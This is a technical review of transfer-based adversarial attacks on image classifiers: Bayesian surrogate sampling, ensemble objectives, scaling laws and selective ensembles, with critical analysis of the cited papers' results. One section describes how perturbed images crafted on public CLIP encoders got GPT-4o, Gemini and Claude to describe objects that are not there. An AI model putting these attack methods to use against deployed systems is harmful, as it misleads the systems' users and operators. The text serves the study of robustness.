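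$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \eta_t\, \nabla_\theta \log p(\theta_t \mid \mathcal{D}) + \sqrt{2\eta_t}\; \xi_t$$

Here $\eta_t$ is the learning rate and $\xi_t$ is a fresh draw of standard Gaussian noise for each parameter. A random batch is enough to estimate the gradient, and the troublesome denominator in Bayes' rule drops out because it doesn't depend on $\theta$. The noise keeps the parameters from settling at a peak of the posterior. When the steps are small, noise of this size makes the parameters spend time in each region in proportion to its posterior probability over the long run.

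In practice, a network with millions of parameters would take far too long to move from one peak to another. The cyclical version divides training into cycles. Each starts with a high learning rate, which moves the parameters away from the last peak, and the attacker discards everything from this stage. The rate then falls along a cosine curve. Near the end of the cycle, the method adds noise and saves one network after each epoch (one pass through the training data). On ImageNet, Gubri and colleagues ran five cycles of 45 epochs and saved three networks in each, for a total of 15 networks from 225 epochs. Adding the noise increased the computation per epoch by less than 0.02%.

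Other methods explore parameters near those of a single trained network. SWAG (stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian) continues training the network at a constant learning rate and records its parameters along the way. It then fits a bell-shaped distribution to these records, centred on their average and with a width set by their spread. The attacker can draw new networks from this distribution, each requiring little computation beyond an update to some of its internal statistics. On ImageNet, the continued training took ten epochs.

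Variational inference chooses a simple family of distributions and looks for the member closest to the posterior. For a distribution $r$ from the family, it maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim r}\big[\log p(\mathcal{D} \mid \theta)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(r \,\|\, p(\theta)\big)$$

The first term rewards parameter values that explain the data, and the second penalises distance from the prior. In the version that Gubri and colleagues tested, the distribution has a single peak, gives each parameter its own mean and variance, and ignores correlations between parameters.

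They also included two methods without a Bayesian derivation. Snapshot ensembles run the same kind of cycles as cSGLD but add no noise and save one network per cycle. Fast geometric ensembling starts from a trained network and runs cycles of only two to four epochs, so its networks stay close together.

### One sampled network per step

Attacking 15 networks might seem to cost 15 times as much as attacking one. Gubri and colleagues avoid this by changing the iterated gradient attack as follows:

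1. Shuffle the sampled networks and start from the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image for the next network only.
3. Complete the step as in the ordinary attack.
4. Repeat with the following network, starting over when the list runs out, until the attack has taken 50 steps.

The attack computes 50 gradients whether the attacker has one network or 30, and it needs only one network in memory at a time. More samples still take more compute to train and more space to store. The attack would never use samples beyond the first 50, so the researchers drew no more than 50 from SWAG. The single-step attack can't spread the networks over several steps, so it has to compute a gradient for every one.

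A random network's gradient equals the average gradient in expectation. Each step is a tenth of the budget, so the errors of single steps can partly cancel. But under an $L_\infty$ budget, the attack keeps only the sign of each gradient, which changes what it optimises. Suppose three networks have gradients of $+1$, $+1$ and $-5$ for one pixel. The average is $-1$, so an attack on all three at once would lower the pixel. An attack on one network at a time takes two steps up and one step down, which raises it. Each step is the same size however steep the network's loss, so a single network can't dominate the attack.

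### Results for a known architecture

The clearest test used ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet. The target was a publicly available network trained by other people. The researchers attacked 5,000 images that it classified correctly, using perturbations of up to 4/255 in $L_\infty$ or 3 in $L_2$, and averaged the results over three runs. The table gives the success rates of the iterated attack, which used 50 gradients per image in every row.

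| Surrogate | Training epochs | Success, $L_\infty$ | Success, $L_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 network | 130 | 57.79% | 64.95% |
| 2 independent networks | 260 | 74.25% | 80.39% |
| cSGLD, 15 samples | 225 | 90.77% | 94.41% |
| 5 independent networks | 650 | 92.81% | 94.53% |
| 15 independent networks | 1,950 | 98.28% | 98.51% |

cSGLD took slightly less training than two independent networks and succeeded on about 16 percentage points more of the images under $L_\infty$. To express such gains as a single number, Gubri and colleagues introduced the Transferability-Deep Ensemble Equivalent (T-DEE), the number of independently trained networks that would reach the same success rate, with linear interpolation between whole numbers. For the iterated $L_\infty$ attack, the T-DEE was 4.34. Training that many networks takes $4.34 \times 130 \approx 564$ epochs, or 2.51 times the 225 epochs of cSGLD.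 Over four attacks and both norms, the T-DEE on ImageNet ranged from 4.34 to 5.98, so matching cSGLD with independent networks would take 2.51 to 3.46 times as much training computation.

The 15 independent networks did even better. One would expect this if independent networks are draws from $q$ and posterior samples are an approximation that takes less compute. The independent networks here weren't quite exact draws from $q$, because whoever trained the target may have used a different recipe.

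The CIFAR-10 results are harder to interpret. Under $L_2$, the iterated attack succeeded on 92.38% of images with cSGLD and on only 62.08% with 15 independent networks. Under $L_\infty$, it succeeded more often with the 15 networks (97.83%) than with cSGLD (92.74%). The networks were the same in both cases, so the attacker can't have known less about the target under $L_2$.

Gubri and colleagues suggest that vanishing gradients are responsible. For two classes, let $s$ be the score that a network turns into the probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$ of the correct class. The gradient of the logarithmic loss is then

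$$\nabla_x L = -(1-p)\, \nabla_x s$$

When the network gives the correct class a probability $p$ close to 1, $1-p$ is tiny, and so is the gradient. Under $L_\infty$ the attack uses only the gradient's signs, so a tiny gradient works as well as a large one unless the computer rounds it to zero. Under $L_2$ the attack divides the gradient by its length, which the attack software can't do reliably when the length is below its numerical tolerance of $10^{-8}$. On CIFAR-10, 59% of the gradients of ordinary networks were below this tolerance, compared with 3% for cSGLD. On ImageNet the share was about 0.1% for both.

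So the largest gains in the paper, including an $L_2$ result on MNIST of 97.65% against 26.46% for 15 networks, probably owe more to the scale of the gradients than to a better approximation of the target. An attacker with a deep ensemble could have recovered much of the difference by rescaling the gradients. The results for ImageNet and for $L_\infty$ attacks on CIFAR-10, where the T-DEE of the iterated attacks was between 2.88 and 3.76, are better evidence that the sampler helps. cSGLD also beat single networks in most tests on architectures outside the surrogate set.

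The comparison between samplers, which used one random seed, suggests that sampling from several peaks matters. On ImageNet, transfer improved mainly when cSGLD moved to a new peak, and fast geometric ensembling, which stays near one peak, was not competitive. On CIFAR-10, samples from within a single cycle also helped, raising the success rate from 81.56% to 87.20% in the second cycle. With enough training, fast geometric ensembling overtook cSGLD there. Gubri and colleagues suspect that the peaks are less well connected on larger data sets. SWAG was efficient on both data sets even though it explores only one peak. On ImageNet, however, it did worse than cSGLD and snapshot ensembles.

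### A Gaussian around one trained network

Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Making Substitute Models More Bayesian Can Enhance Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, start from a trained network. They centre a Gaussian distribution on its parameters $\hat\theta$, with the same width $\sigma$ in every direction, and draw a new surrogate network from it at each step of the attack. The number of surrogates is limited only by the number of steps.

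They call this distribution a posterior, but the attacker sets $\sigma$ by hand rather than deriving the distribution from Bayes' rule. In a first experiment, they varied $\sigma$ and reported which value transferred best. They treat all directions alike because the distribution of possible targets is unknown and nearly infeasible to estimate. That position is more modest than the claim that training follows the posterior, and it makes their results weaker evidence for that claim.

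Random noise in the parameters makes a network less accurate, and inaccurate surrogates are poor stand-ins for a target. Li and colleagues therefore fine-tune the centre so that the networks around it also work well. Averaging the loss over many noisy copies would be expensive, so they minimise the loss of a bad case instead:

$$\min_{\hat\theta}\; \max_{\Delta}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(x_i,\, y_i,\, \hat\theta + \Delta)$$

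Here $\Delta$ must stay within the region where the Gaussian is reasonably dense. For small changes the loss is nearly linear, so the worst $\Delta$ points along the gradient $g$ of the training loss with respect to the parameters, $\Delta^* = \lambda\, g / \|g\|$, where $\lambda$ sets its length. The method then computes a second gradient at parameters shifted by $\Delta^*$ and combines the two gradients to update $\hat\theta$. This moves the centre towards flat regions, where small changes in the parameters do little harm. In one check on CIFAR-10, the accuracy of the least accurate of 100 sampled networks rose from 90.59% to 91.91%. Fine-tuning took ten epochs, and Li and colleagues also used the resulting checkpoints to add SWAG's estimate of the spread.

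Each stage of the method raised the success rate. With a ResNet-18 surrogate on CIFAR-10 and a budget of 4/255, the average over six other architectures was:

- 43.06% for the ordinary iterated attack on one network;
- 57.36% with Gaussian noise in the parameters;
- 78.98% with fine-tuning;
- 83.38% with SWAG's spread in addition.

On ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, the complete method raised the average attack success rate against ten other architectures from 27.69% to 91.33%. LGV, a 2022 method that collects networks while fine-tuning at a constant, high learning rate, reached 72.28%.

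These averages exclude the surrogate's own architecture, so they don't measure how much sampling helps when only the parameters are unknown. The tables have a column for that architecture, but the ordinary attack already scores 100% in it, as one would expect if the target were the surrogate's own starting network.

Li and colleagues also compare their method directly with cSGLD, reporting 97.14% for theirs and 78.71% for cSGLD against ResNet-50 at 4/255. That cSGLD run lasted 135 epochs. The 225-epoch run in the table above reached 90.77%, which cuts the lead from about 18 points to about 6. If the target was again the network they fine-tuned to get the surrogate, the rest of the lead may not reflect better sampling either.

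A follow-up, *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples via Bayesian Attacks* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023), adds noise to the input as well, on the grounds that models preprocess images differently and so receive the same picture in slightly different forms. Each step of the attack now averages the loss over five sampled networks and five noisy copies of the image, or 25 combinations instead of one. Fine-tuning now guards against the worst input noise as well as the worst parameter noise. On a new set of ten ImageNet targets, several of which are transformers and harder to fool with images crafted on a ResNet-50, the average success rate rose from 56.06% with the earlier method to 75.20%.

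A test of the separate parts suggests that most of the gain from fine-tuning came from worst-case input noise. The average was 47.66% when fine-tuning used neither kind of worst-case noise, 74.33% with worst-case input noise alone, and 75.60% with the best combination of the two. The attack drew its networks from a distribution in all three cases, so this doesn't show that sampling is useless. But Li and colleagues note that fine-tuning on perturbed inputs resembles adversarial training, in which a developer trains a model on attacked examples. The gain may therefore come largely from a surrogate with different gradients, and only slightly from a better distribution over the target's parameters.

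### Do averaged gradients vanish?

Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues proved in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* (2020) that, in an idealised limit, the gradient of the loss averaged over the posterior is zero at almost every data point. This seemed to undermine the whole approach, because an attacker who averaged gradients over posterior samples would then have no direction in which to move.

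The proof uses the fact that real inputs occupy only a small part of the space of possible inputs. Images of digits, for instance, form something like a thin sheet in the space of all pixel patterns. With unlimited data and a large enough network, training brings the loss to zero everywhere on the sheet, so moving along it doesn't raise the loss. Off the sheet there are no data. If the prior is uninformative, all networks that agree on the sheet have the same posterior probability, and for each network whose loss rises in some direction off the sheet there is another with exactly the opposite gradient. In the average, they cancel. (A smooth loss that can't be negative has zero gradient wherever it is zero, even for a single network, so the cancellation matters only where training leaves some loss.)

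To support the theorem, Carbone and colleagues used HMC and variational inference to train networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes. The averaged gradients shrank towards zero with more samples, while the gradients of individual networks stayed far from zero. They also reported that two standard gradient attacks failed. They acknowledged that the theorem assumes unlimited data, exact posterior samples and a uniform prior, but expected considerable protection in practice.

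Even perfect cancellation would protect only a Bayesian target. Suppose two equally probable networks give the correct class scores of $1 + 2t$ and $1 - 2t$, where $t$ is the distance moved off the sheet, and a network is wrong when its score is negative. At $t = 0$ the two slopes cancel. At $t = 0.6$ the scores are $2.2$ and $-0.2$, so the second network is wrong. A Bayesian target, which averages the two networks' probabilities, still gives the correct class a probability of about 0.68. A conventional target is one of the two networks, so an attacker who moves 0.6 in either direction fools it with probability one half.

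The average loss in this example rises from 0.31 at $t = 0$ to 0.45 at $t = 0.6$, and by symmetry it rises equally in the other direction. The gradient vanishes at the lowest point of the average loss, which is the worst place for the attacker to stay. If she starts from a random point nearby and follows the average gradient, she moves further away from it. Using one network per step could get her stuck, however, because signed steps based on the two networks would go in opposite directions.

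Gubri and colleagues replied by counting how many gradients fell below $10^{-8}$ before and after averaging over 15 networks. For a small network on MNIST sampled with HMC, the share was 85.61% before averaging and 85.62% after, so most of the vanishing happened inside individual networks. The main exception was variational inference on the same network, where the share rose from 60.61% to 82.00%. On ImageNet and CIFAR-10, few gradients vanished with variational inference, and averaging slightly reduced the share. The theorem therefore doesn't seem to explain most of the vanishing that attackers meet in practice. However, the count is a crude measure, because averaging could shrink a gradient a hundredfold and still leave it above the threshold.

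In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) later disputed the reported robustness itself, though they accept the theorem as a statement about infinite data. They examined the code behind several earlier claims, including those of Carbone and colleagues, and concluded that the apparent robustness came from implementation errors and disappeared once they fixed those errors. They also trained their own Bayesian networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 using four methods, including HMC, and none of the networks withstood even fairly simple attacks.

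They also point out that some tests used a weaker attack than necessary. Against a Bayesian target, the attacker should raise the loss of the averaged prediction. Some evaluations instead averaged the gradients of the separate networks, which raises the average of their losses. Suppose there are two classes, and one perturbation leaves two sampled networks with probabilities of 0.02 and 0.99 for the correct class, while another leaves both with 0.3. The first has the higher average loss, 1.96 against 1.20, but its average probability is 0.505, so the Bayesian target still answers correctly. The second fools the Bayesian target and both networks. Li and colleagues write the two optimisation problems as if they were equal, so their attack, like that of Gubri and colleagues, might improve with a different loss, even with the same samples.

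The dispute also affects the best available test of whether accurate posterior samples make good surrogates. On MNIST, with a small network of known architecture, Gubri and colleagues' HMC surrogates fooled the target on 1.24% of images under $L_\infty$, compared with 58.77% for one ordinary network and 61.75% for cSGLD. Taken at face value, this counts heavily against the claim that an attack on the posterior is an attack on the likely target, since HMC should give the most accurate samples. Tiny gradients alone can't explain the result, because 78% of the ordinary network's gradients were also below the limit and its attack still worked. But Gubri and colleagues trained the HMC surrogates with the code and settings of Carbone and colleagues, whose results Feng and colleagues attribute to implementation errors. Unless someone repeats the test with independent code, we can't tell whether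 the posterior argument or the software is at fault.

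## Unknown architecture: attacking several candidate models at once

An attacker can sample one architecture's parameters very well and still fail because the target has a different architecture. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, tested transfer attacks under common settings, with a ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a budget of 16/255. A common iterative baseline attack fooled a VGG-16, another convolutional network, on 57.9% of images. It fooled a vision transformer, which treats an image as a sequence of patches, on only 14.5%. The choice of layers had hardly mattered in the 2016 experiments of Papernot and colleagues, but those experiments used much simpler images.

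The usual remedy is to attack several architectures at once. This approach goes back to *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016), which used five public ImageNet networks (three ResNets of different depths, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet) and 100 photographs that all five classified correctly. The paper tested the attack on each network in turn, using only the others as surrogates. With one surrogate, the attack succeeded on 61% to 95% of images, depending on the pair of networks. Using all four raised the range to 94% to 100%, with smaller perturbations.

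The gain was larger for targeted attacks, in which the attacker wants one particular wrong label. Other networks gave the chosen label to only 0% to 4% of the images made with a single surrogate. With four surrogates, the rate was 11% for GoogLeNet, 24% for VGG-16 and 38% to 46% for the ResNets, for which the surrogates always included two other ResNets.

These perturbations were large by later standards. Liu and colleagues measured a root mean square change per pixel of about 17 brightness steps for the untargeted attack and about 30 for the targeted one. Under the now common budget of 16/255, this change can't exceed 16 steps.

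They also submitted images to Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service, without knowing anything about its models or training data. By their own judgement, 18% of the targeted images made using four surrogates got a label close to the intended one, compared with 2% of those made using VGG-16 alone. The four-surrogate images were also more heavily altered (about 31 steps against 24), but that probably doesn't explain the difference, because larger changes hadn't helped target labels transfer from a single surrogate in their other tests.

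### What to average

The attacker has $K$ surrogates with weights $w_k$ that add up to one, and has to combine them into one loss. A network first computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and the softmax function then turns these into probabilities. Write $l_k$ for the logits of surrogate $k$ and $p_k$ for its probability of the correct class $y$. She can average the losses, the probabilities or the logits:

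$$J_{\text{loss}} = -\sum_k w_k \log p_k, \qquad J_{\text{prob}} = -\log \sum_k w_k\, p_k, \qquad J_{\text{logit}} = -\log\, \mathrm{softmax}\Big(\sum_k w_k\, l_k\Big)_y$$

With one surrogate these are identical. With several, they differ in how much each surrogate influences the next step. For two classes, let $s_k$ be the logit of the correct class minus that of the other, so that $p_k = 1/(1+e^{-s_k})$. Up to a positive factor that doesn't affect the direction, the gradients are

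$$-\sum_k w_k (1-p_k)\, \nabla s_k, \qquad -\sum_k w_k\, p_k(1-p_k)\, \nabla s_k, \qquad -\sum_k w_k\, \nabla s_k$$

in the same order. Suppose three surrogates have equal weights and equally steep scores. One resists the attack with $p = 0.99$, one is on its boundary with $p = 0.5$, and the attack has already fooled the third, with $p = 0.01$. The table gives each surrogate's share of the gradient. In the targeted row, the attacker minimises the negative log-probability of the label she wants.

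| What the attacker averages | Resisting | On the boundary | Already fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses, untargeted | 1% | 33% | 66% |
| Losses, targeted | 66% | 33% | 1% |
| Probabilities | 4% | 93% | 4% |
| Logits | 33% | 33% | 33% |

So averaging losses works well for a targeted attack but poorly for an untargeted one, where most of the effort goes into a model that is already wrong. Averaging probabilities concentrates on models near the boundary and can put little weight on the rest. If three of four surrogates assign probability 1 to the attacker's label and the fourth assigns it 0, the loss on the averaged probability is $-\log 0.75 \approx 0.29$, while the average of the four losses is infinite.

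The formula in Liu and colleagues (2016) averages probabilities, and the team noted that nothing in this objective forces every member of the ensemble to err. A surrogate gave the chosen label on between 63% and 99% of their targeted images, depending on the network and the set. Later papers disagree about which rule the team used, possibly because the team computed a separate update for each network and added up the updates.

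Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, compared the three rules and found that averaging logits worked best across several attacks and surrogate sets. The table suggests that, at least for untargeted attacks, this is because a surrogate that is not yet fooled keeps its full influence. However, logit scales vary between networks, and a network whose logits are twice as steep counts twice as much. A surrogate fooled by a wide margin can also outweigh others that are not yet fooled, as in Perdomo and Singer's averaged linear models.

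The same paper introduced momentum, which most later ensemble attacks use. The attacker keeps a running sum of past gradients, each scaled to the same length, and steps along the sum instead of the latest gradient. Momentum raised the success rate of the iterated attack from 22.8% to 48.8% with Inception v3 as the surrogate and Inception v4 as the target.

### Ensembles and model averages

If the attacker averages probabilities and uses her beliefs as weights, an ensemble attack has the same formula as model averaging. Unlike the ensemble attack, model averaging assumes that exactly one candidate is the target, and its weights express doubt about which. As the attacker gathers informative data, such as the target's own answers, small differences in fit multiply over the examples and the weights concentrate on one candidate. In an equal-weight ensemble of two, each weight stays at one half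 whatever the data.

Concentrating on the favoured candidate is right if it is the target, but can fail if neither candidate is. Suppose the input is again $(0.6, 0.6)$, the step is at most 1 in $L_2$ distance, and the two candidates have scores $x_1$ and $x_2$. The real target has the score $(x_1 + x_2)/2$. If the data slightly favour the first candidate, the attacker ends up attacking it alone and lowers $x_1$ to $-0.4$. This leaves the target's score at $0.1$, so the attack fails. An attack on the equal-weight ensemble takes the diagonal step, which lowers both coordinates to about $-0.11$ and fools the target.

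Suppose the budget is 0.7 and the first candidate is the target. An attack on that candidate alone lowers $x_1$ to $-0.1$ and succeeds, while the diagonal step lowers it only to about $0.1$ and fails.

In a test with a held-out architecture, the candidate set doesn't contain the target, so the attack works only if the surrogates share weaknesses with it. Such a test is therefore a test of an ensemble, even if the attacker draws each architecture's parameters by a Bayesian method.

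### Results with the target's architecture held out

Gubri and colleagues ran such tests on ImageNet with five architectures, holding out one at a time. For each of the other four, they either trained one ordinary network or ran cSGLD once, the sampler that saves several networks from a single training run. Both options took 135 epochs per architecture, and both attacks computed one gradient per architecture at each step. With ResNet-50 held out, cSGLD raised the $L_\infty$ success rate from 69.65% to 92.21%.

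The researchers also attacked the other four targets from a ResNet-50 alone, so one can compare the value of sampling parameters with the value of adding architectures:

| Held-out target | ResNet-50, one network | ResNet-50, cSGLD | Four architectures, one network each | Four architectures, cSGLD each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-50 | 32.29% | 65.11% | 69.01% | 89.83% |
| DenseNet-121 | 23.43% | 61.49% | 61.00% | 90.86% |
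| MNASNet | 22.52% | 51.81% | 82.25% | 95.85% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 12.77% | 31.11% | 49.71% | 79.40% |

Against DenseNet-121, sampling the parameters of one wrong architecture worked as well as using four wrong architectures, with a quarter of the training. Against MNASNet, adding architectures helped far more than adding parameter samples, perhaps because the four included EfficientNet-B0, whose building blocks are similar to MNASNet's. Combining the two worked best in every case. Samples from a ResNet's posterior help against a DenseNet even though they carry no information about the DenseNet's parameters. Gubri and colleagues suggest that the directions that fool many versions of one architecture partly coincide with those that fool another.

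On CIFAR-10, however, four independently trained networks per architecture beat cSGLD under $L_\infty$ on all five held-out architectures, though by half a point or less on two of them. With VGG-19 held out, the four networks reached 59.08%, compared with 45.17% for cSGLD and 45.55% for one network per architecture. The four networks took four times as much training. As with a known architecture, an attacker with enough compute does better to train networks independently.

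VGG-19 was hard to fool even though the closely related VGG-16 was in the surrogate set. The other three surrogates were all residual networks, so weighting the four architectures equally put three quarters of the weight on one family. An attacker who thought the developer was as likely to have used a VGG as a residual network should have put half her weight on VGG-16. Gubri and colleagues kept the weights equal, so we don't know how much that would have helped.

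Some evidence suggests that using more surrogate architectures improves an ensemble attack even when the total number of networks stays the same. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* (2025) tested several ensemble attacks with four, six and eight surrogate architectures against nine transformers and eight convolutional networks. The average success rate of every attack rose with the number of architectures. This included an attack that uses several saved training stages of each surrogate, for which the total stayed at 28 networks. However, the added architectures may simply have been better surrogates.

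### How success grows with the number of surrogates

Until recently, most ensemble attacks used fewer than five surrogates. In *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024, not the 2016 team) used up to 64. They treat transfer as a generalisation problem, in which the surrogates are the training data and the target is a new example from the same population.

Let $\mathbb{L}(x)$ be the average loss over the whole population of models, for a targeted attack that tries to make this loss small. Let $x^*$ be the image that minimises it within the budget, and $\hat{x}_T$ the image that minimises the average loss over $T$ surrogates. If the surrogates are independent draws from the population and $\hat{x}_T$ converges to $x^*$, the theorem states that

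$$\sqrt{T}\,(\hat{x}_T - x^*) \to \mathcal{N}\big(0,\; H^{-1} C H^{-1}\big), \qquad \mathbb{L}(\hat{x}_T) - \mathbb{L}(x^*) = O(1/T)$$

Here $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $\mathbb{L}$ at $x^*$, and $C$ measures how much the gradients at $x^*$ vary between models. The distance to the best image shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$, and the excess loss like $1/T$.

The proof starts at $x^*$, where the average gradient over the population is zero. The average over $T$ independent surrogates therefore differs from zero there by an amount of order $1/\sqrt{T}$. To make the surrogates' average gradient zero, the image has to move by that amount divided by the curvature. Near a minimum the loss grows with the square of the distance, so this move raises the population loss by an amount of order $1/T$.

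This reasoning doesn't fit the attack very well. The proof assumes that the gradient is zero at the best image, but the perturbation budget normally stops the attacker before that point. The theorem also holds only in the limit of many surrogates, and 64 is far from that limit. For the standard classification loss, the researchers derive an excess of order $D/2T$, where $D$ is the number of input values. A colour image of $224 \times 224$ pixels has 150,528 values, so for $T = 64$ this comes to about 1,176, but the measured losses were mostly between 0 and 10. The researchers present the theorems as motivation and say that they aren't directly related to the empirical results.

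For the experiments they collected 64 public image classifiers and chose seven targets with other architectures, among them Swin transformers, ConvNeXts and ResNeXts. They altered 100 images within a budget of 8/255 to make the targets see a cat, a car, a ship, a deer or a bird. The number of surrogates went from 1 to 64 in doublings, with a random selection each time. They fitted the success rate with the formula

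$$\text{success rate} = \alpha \log T + C$$

where $\alpha$ and $C$ depend on the target model and the chosen label. Each doubling of the surrogate set thus adds the same number of percentage points. Going from 32 surrogates to 64 helps as much as going from one to two. The paper describes the convergence as exponential, but this is misleading: the attacker needs exponentially many surrogates for a steady gain.

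The fit is decent but not very precise. The mean squared error was between 0.0023 and 0.0040 for the five labels, or a typical miss of 5 to 6 percentage points. With 100 images, a success rate near 50% has an error of about 5 points from chance alone. Over six doublings, such data can't distinguish a logarithm from a curve that bends gently.

The straight line must bend eventually, because a logarithm grows without limit and a success rate can't exceed 100%. If the rate rose from 20% with one surrogate to 65% with 64, a gain of 7.5 points per doubling, the formula would predict complete success at about 1,600 surrogates and an impossible rate beyond that. In their untargeted tests, the researchers had to cut the perturbation budget to 2/255 because the rate otherwise quickly reached 100%. The straight line is best understood as the middle part of an S-shaped curve. That curve may also level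 off well below 100%, if even the best image for the surrogate population doesn't fool the target.

Liu and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that their surrogates aren't independent draws. All the models are public and trained on ImageNet, and the 64 include eight RegNets and seven VGG networks. Related surrogates add less information than their number suggests. If the deviations of any two surrogates' gradients from the population average have correlation $\rho$, then averaging $T$ of them is as good as averaging

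$$\frac{T}{1 + (T-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With $\rho = 0.1$, 64 surrogates are worth about nine, and no number of them is worth more than ten. The targets, too, come from the same pool of public ImageNet classifiers, which makes them easier to hit than a private model with other training data. *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* (2024) also derives an upper bound on how far an ensemble attack falls short, and finds a trade-off between how strongly the attack fools the surrogates and how diverse they are.

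### Commercial models from 2024

The same team tried the approach on commercial models that accept images and answer in text. Their surrogates were 12 public image encoders, most of them versions of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. An encoder turns an image into a list of numbers, and the attacker changes the picture until all 12 encoders give it numbers similar to those of, for example, a cat picture. A GPT model judged the attack successful if the commercial model's description mentioned the intended object.

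The table gives the success rates for three models that came out in 2024. The last two columns are averages over the five objects.

| Target model | Cat, 16/255 | Bird, 16/255 | Ship, 16/255 | Deer, 16/255 | Car, 16/255 | Average, 16/255 | Average, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99% | 97% | 91% | 89% | 52% | 85.6% | 46.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 92% | 83% | 82% | 82% | 50% | 77.8% | 31.6% |
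| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91% | 80% | 79% | 74% | 42% | 73.2% | 38.0% |

The paper's headline figure of more than 90% for GPT-4o therefore holds for three of the five objects, at the larger budget. Under a stricter criterion, which rejects an image if the description mentions noise or poor quality, the rates at 8/255 were about ten points lower. All three models have had several successors, and these rates may not apply to them. Still, the attackers often succeeded using a dozen downloaded encoders, without access to the targets' architecture, parameters or training data.

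### Conflicting gradients

A larger ensemble is also harder to attack. When Liu and colleagues (2024) averaged the outputs of up to 30 surrogates in an ordinary momentum attack, the combined gradient shrank towards zero after ten steps. They call this gradient conflict, and suspect that the gradients of ordinary networks point in roughly random directions and cancel out.

The 2016 team had already found that the gradients of its five networks were almost perpendicular to each other. The average of $T$ perpendicular gradients of length 1 has length $1/\sqrt{T}$, and the cosine of its angle with each of them is also $1/\sqrt{T}$. The angle is 60 degrees for four surrogates and about 83 degrees for 64. The short length does little harm under an $L_\infty$ budget, because the attack uses only the signs of the average gradient. The wide angle does slow the attack. With 64 surrogates, a step along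 the average reduces each surrogate's loss only an eighth as fast as a step of the same length along that surrogate's own gradient.

Perpendicular gradients don't cancel completely, though. The average vanishes only if some gradients oppose others, so that a step that helps against one surrogate hurts against another. The average also vanishes when the attack reaches a low point of the average loss, so the two cases can't be distinguished by the size of the gradient. The conflict mostly slows plain averaging rather than stopping it. The success rate of the momentum attack still rose with the number of surrogates, but it stayed below that of better optimisers, and the logarithmic law held only for those optimisers.

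One of these is the Common Weakness Attack, from *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* (2023). Its premise is that an image transfers well if it lies near a low point of every surrogate's loss and the losses are flat there. One part of the attack searches for flat regions, and another increases the similarity between the surrogates' gradients. In the version the 2024 team used, the attacker takes a small step using one surrogate's gradient, then computes the next surrogate's gradient at the new position, and so on through the set. She uses the total displacement as the direction for the real step.

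A short calculation shows why this favours agreement. Take two surrogates with gradients $g_1$ and $g_2$, second-derivative matrices $H_1$ and $H_2$, and small steps of size $\beta$. After a step of $-\beta g_1$, the second surrogate's gradient is about $g_2 - \beta H_2 g_1$. Averaged over the two possible orders, the total displacement is

$$-\beta\,(g_1 + g_2) + \frac{\beta^2}{2}\,(H_2 g_1 + H_1 g_2) = -\beta\,(g_1 + g_2) + \frac{\beta^2}{2}\,\nabla (g_1 \cdot g_2)$$

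The first term is the ordinary ensemble step. The second moves the image towards places where $g_1 \cdot g_2$ is larger. This attack scales all gradients to the same length, so the product is the cosine of the angle between them, and a larger value means that the two gradients point in more similar directions.

### Changing the surrogates from step to step

An attack that uses 64 surrogates at every step needs a lot of time and memory. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reduces both with the Selective Ensemble Attack, which draws a few surrogates at random from a larger pool at each step and averages their logits. Gubri and colleagues had used the same idea for parameter samples, with one network per architecture at each step.

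The researchers drew 4 of 20 public convolutional networks as surrogates at each of ten steps, limiting the perturbation to 16/255. If the draws are independent, an attack uses about 18 of the 20 networks at least once. They tested eight targets: two convolutional networks, two transformers and four defended models. The table gives average success rates for the momentum attack, with the computing time for 1,000 images and the peak memory. SVRE, SMER and the Common Weakness Attack are more elaborate methods that use the same surrogates at every step. SVRE reduces the variance of the gradients, and SMER takes the surrogates in small batches and reweights them.

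| Attack | Success | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four fixed surrogates, plain averaging | 72.6% | | |
| Common Weakness Attack, four fixed | 73.2% | 9.1 min | 20.1 GB |
| SVRE, four fixed | 79.8% | 36.8 min | 15.5 GB |
| SMER, four fixed | 80.4% | 92.9 min | 21.9 GB |
| Selective Ensemble Attack, 4 of 20 | 88.4% | 5.9 min | 14.1 GB |
| All 20 at every step | 93.2% | | |

The Selective Ensemble Attack closes roughly three quarters of the gap between using 4 fixed surrogates and using all 20, with about a fifth of the computation that plain averaging over all 20 needs. When Yang and colleagues replaced momentum with each of seven other techniques, the gain was often smaller, and the average gain over all eight techniques was 8.5 points.

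The comparison with the elaborate methods is uneven, because the Selective Ensemble Attack could draw on 20 models and they had four. The results therefore reflect the extra models more than the quality of the algorithms. Wang and colleagues warn of similar problems in the wider literature, where some published transfer attacks failed to beat established baselines when tested under the same settings. The Common Weakness Attack also does much worse here than its role in the scaling study would suggest, probably because four surrogates and ten steps leave little conflict for it to resolve.

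Selecting surrogates at random worked better than learning which to pick. With two surrogates per step, Yang and colleagues reached 85.5% by going through the pool without repeats, 83.5% with independent draws, and 83.0% when an optimiser learned the selection. Their random draws picked all surrogates equally often, but an attacker can easily draw each architecture as often as she thinks developers deploy it. Over many steps, the attack then approximates the weighted average.

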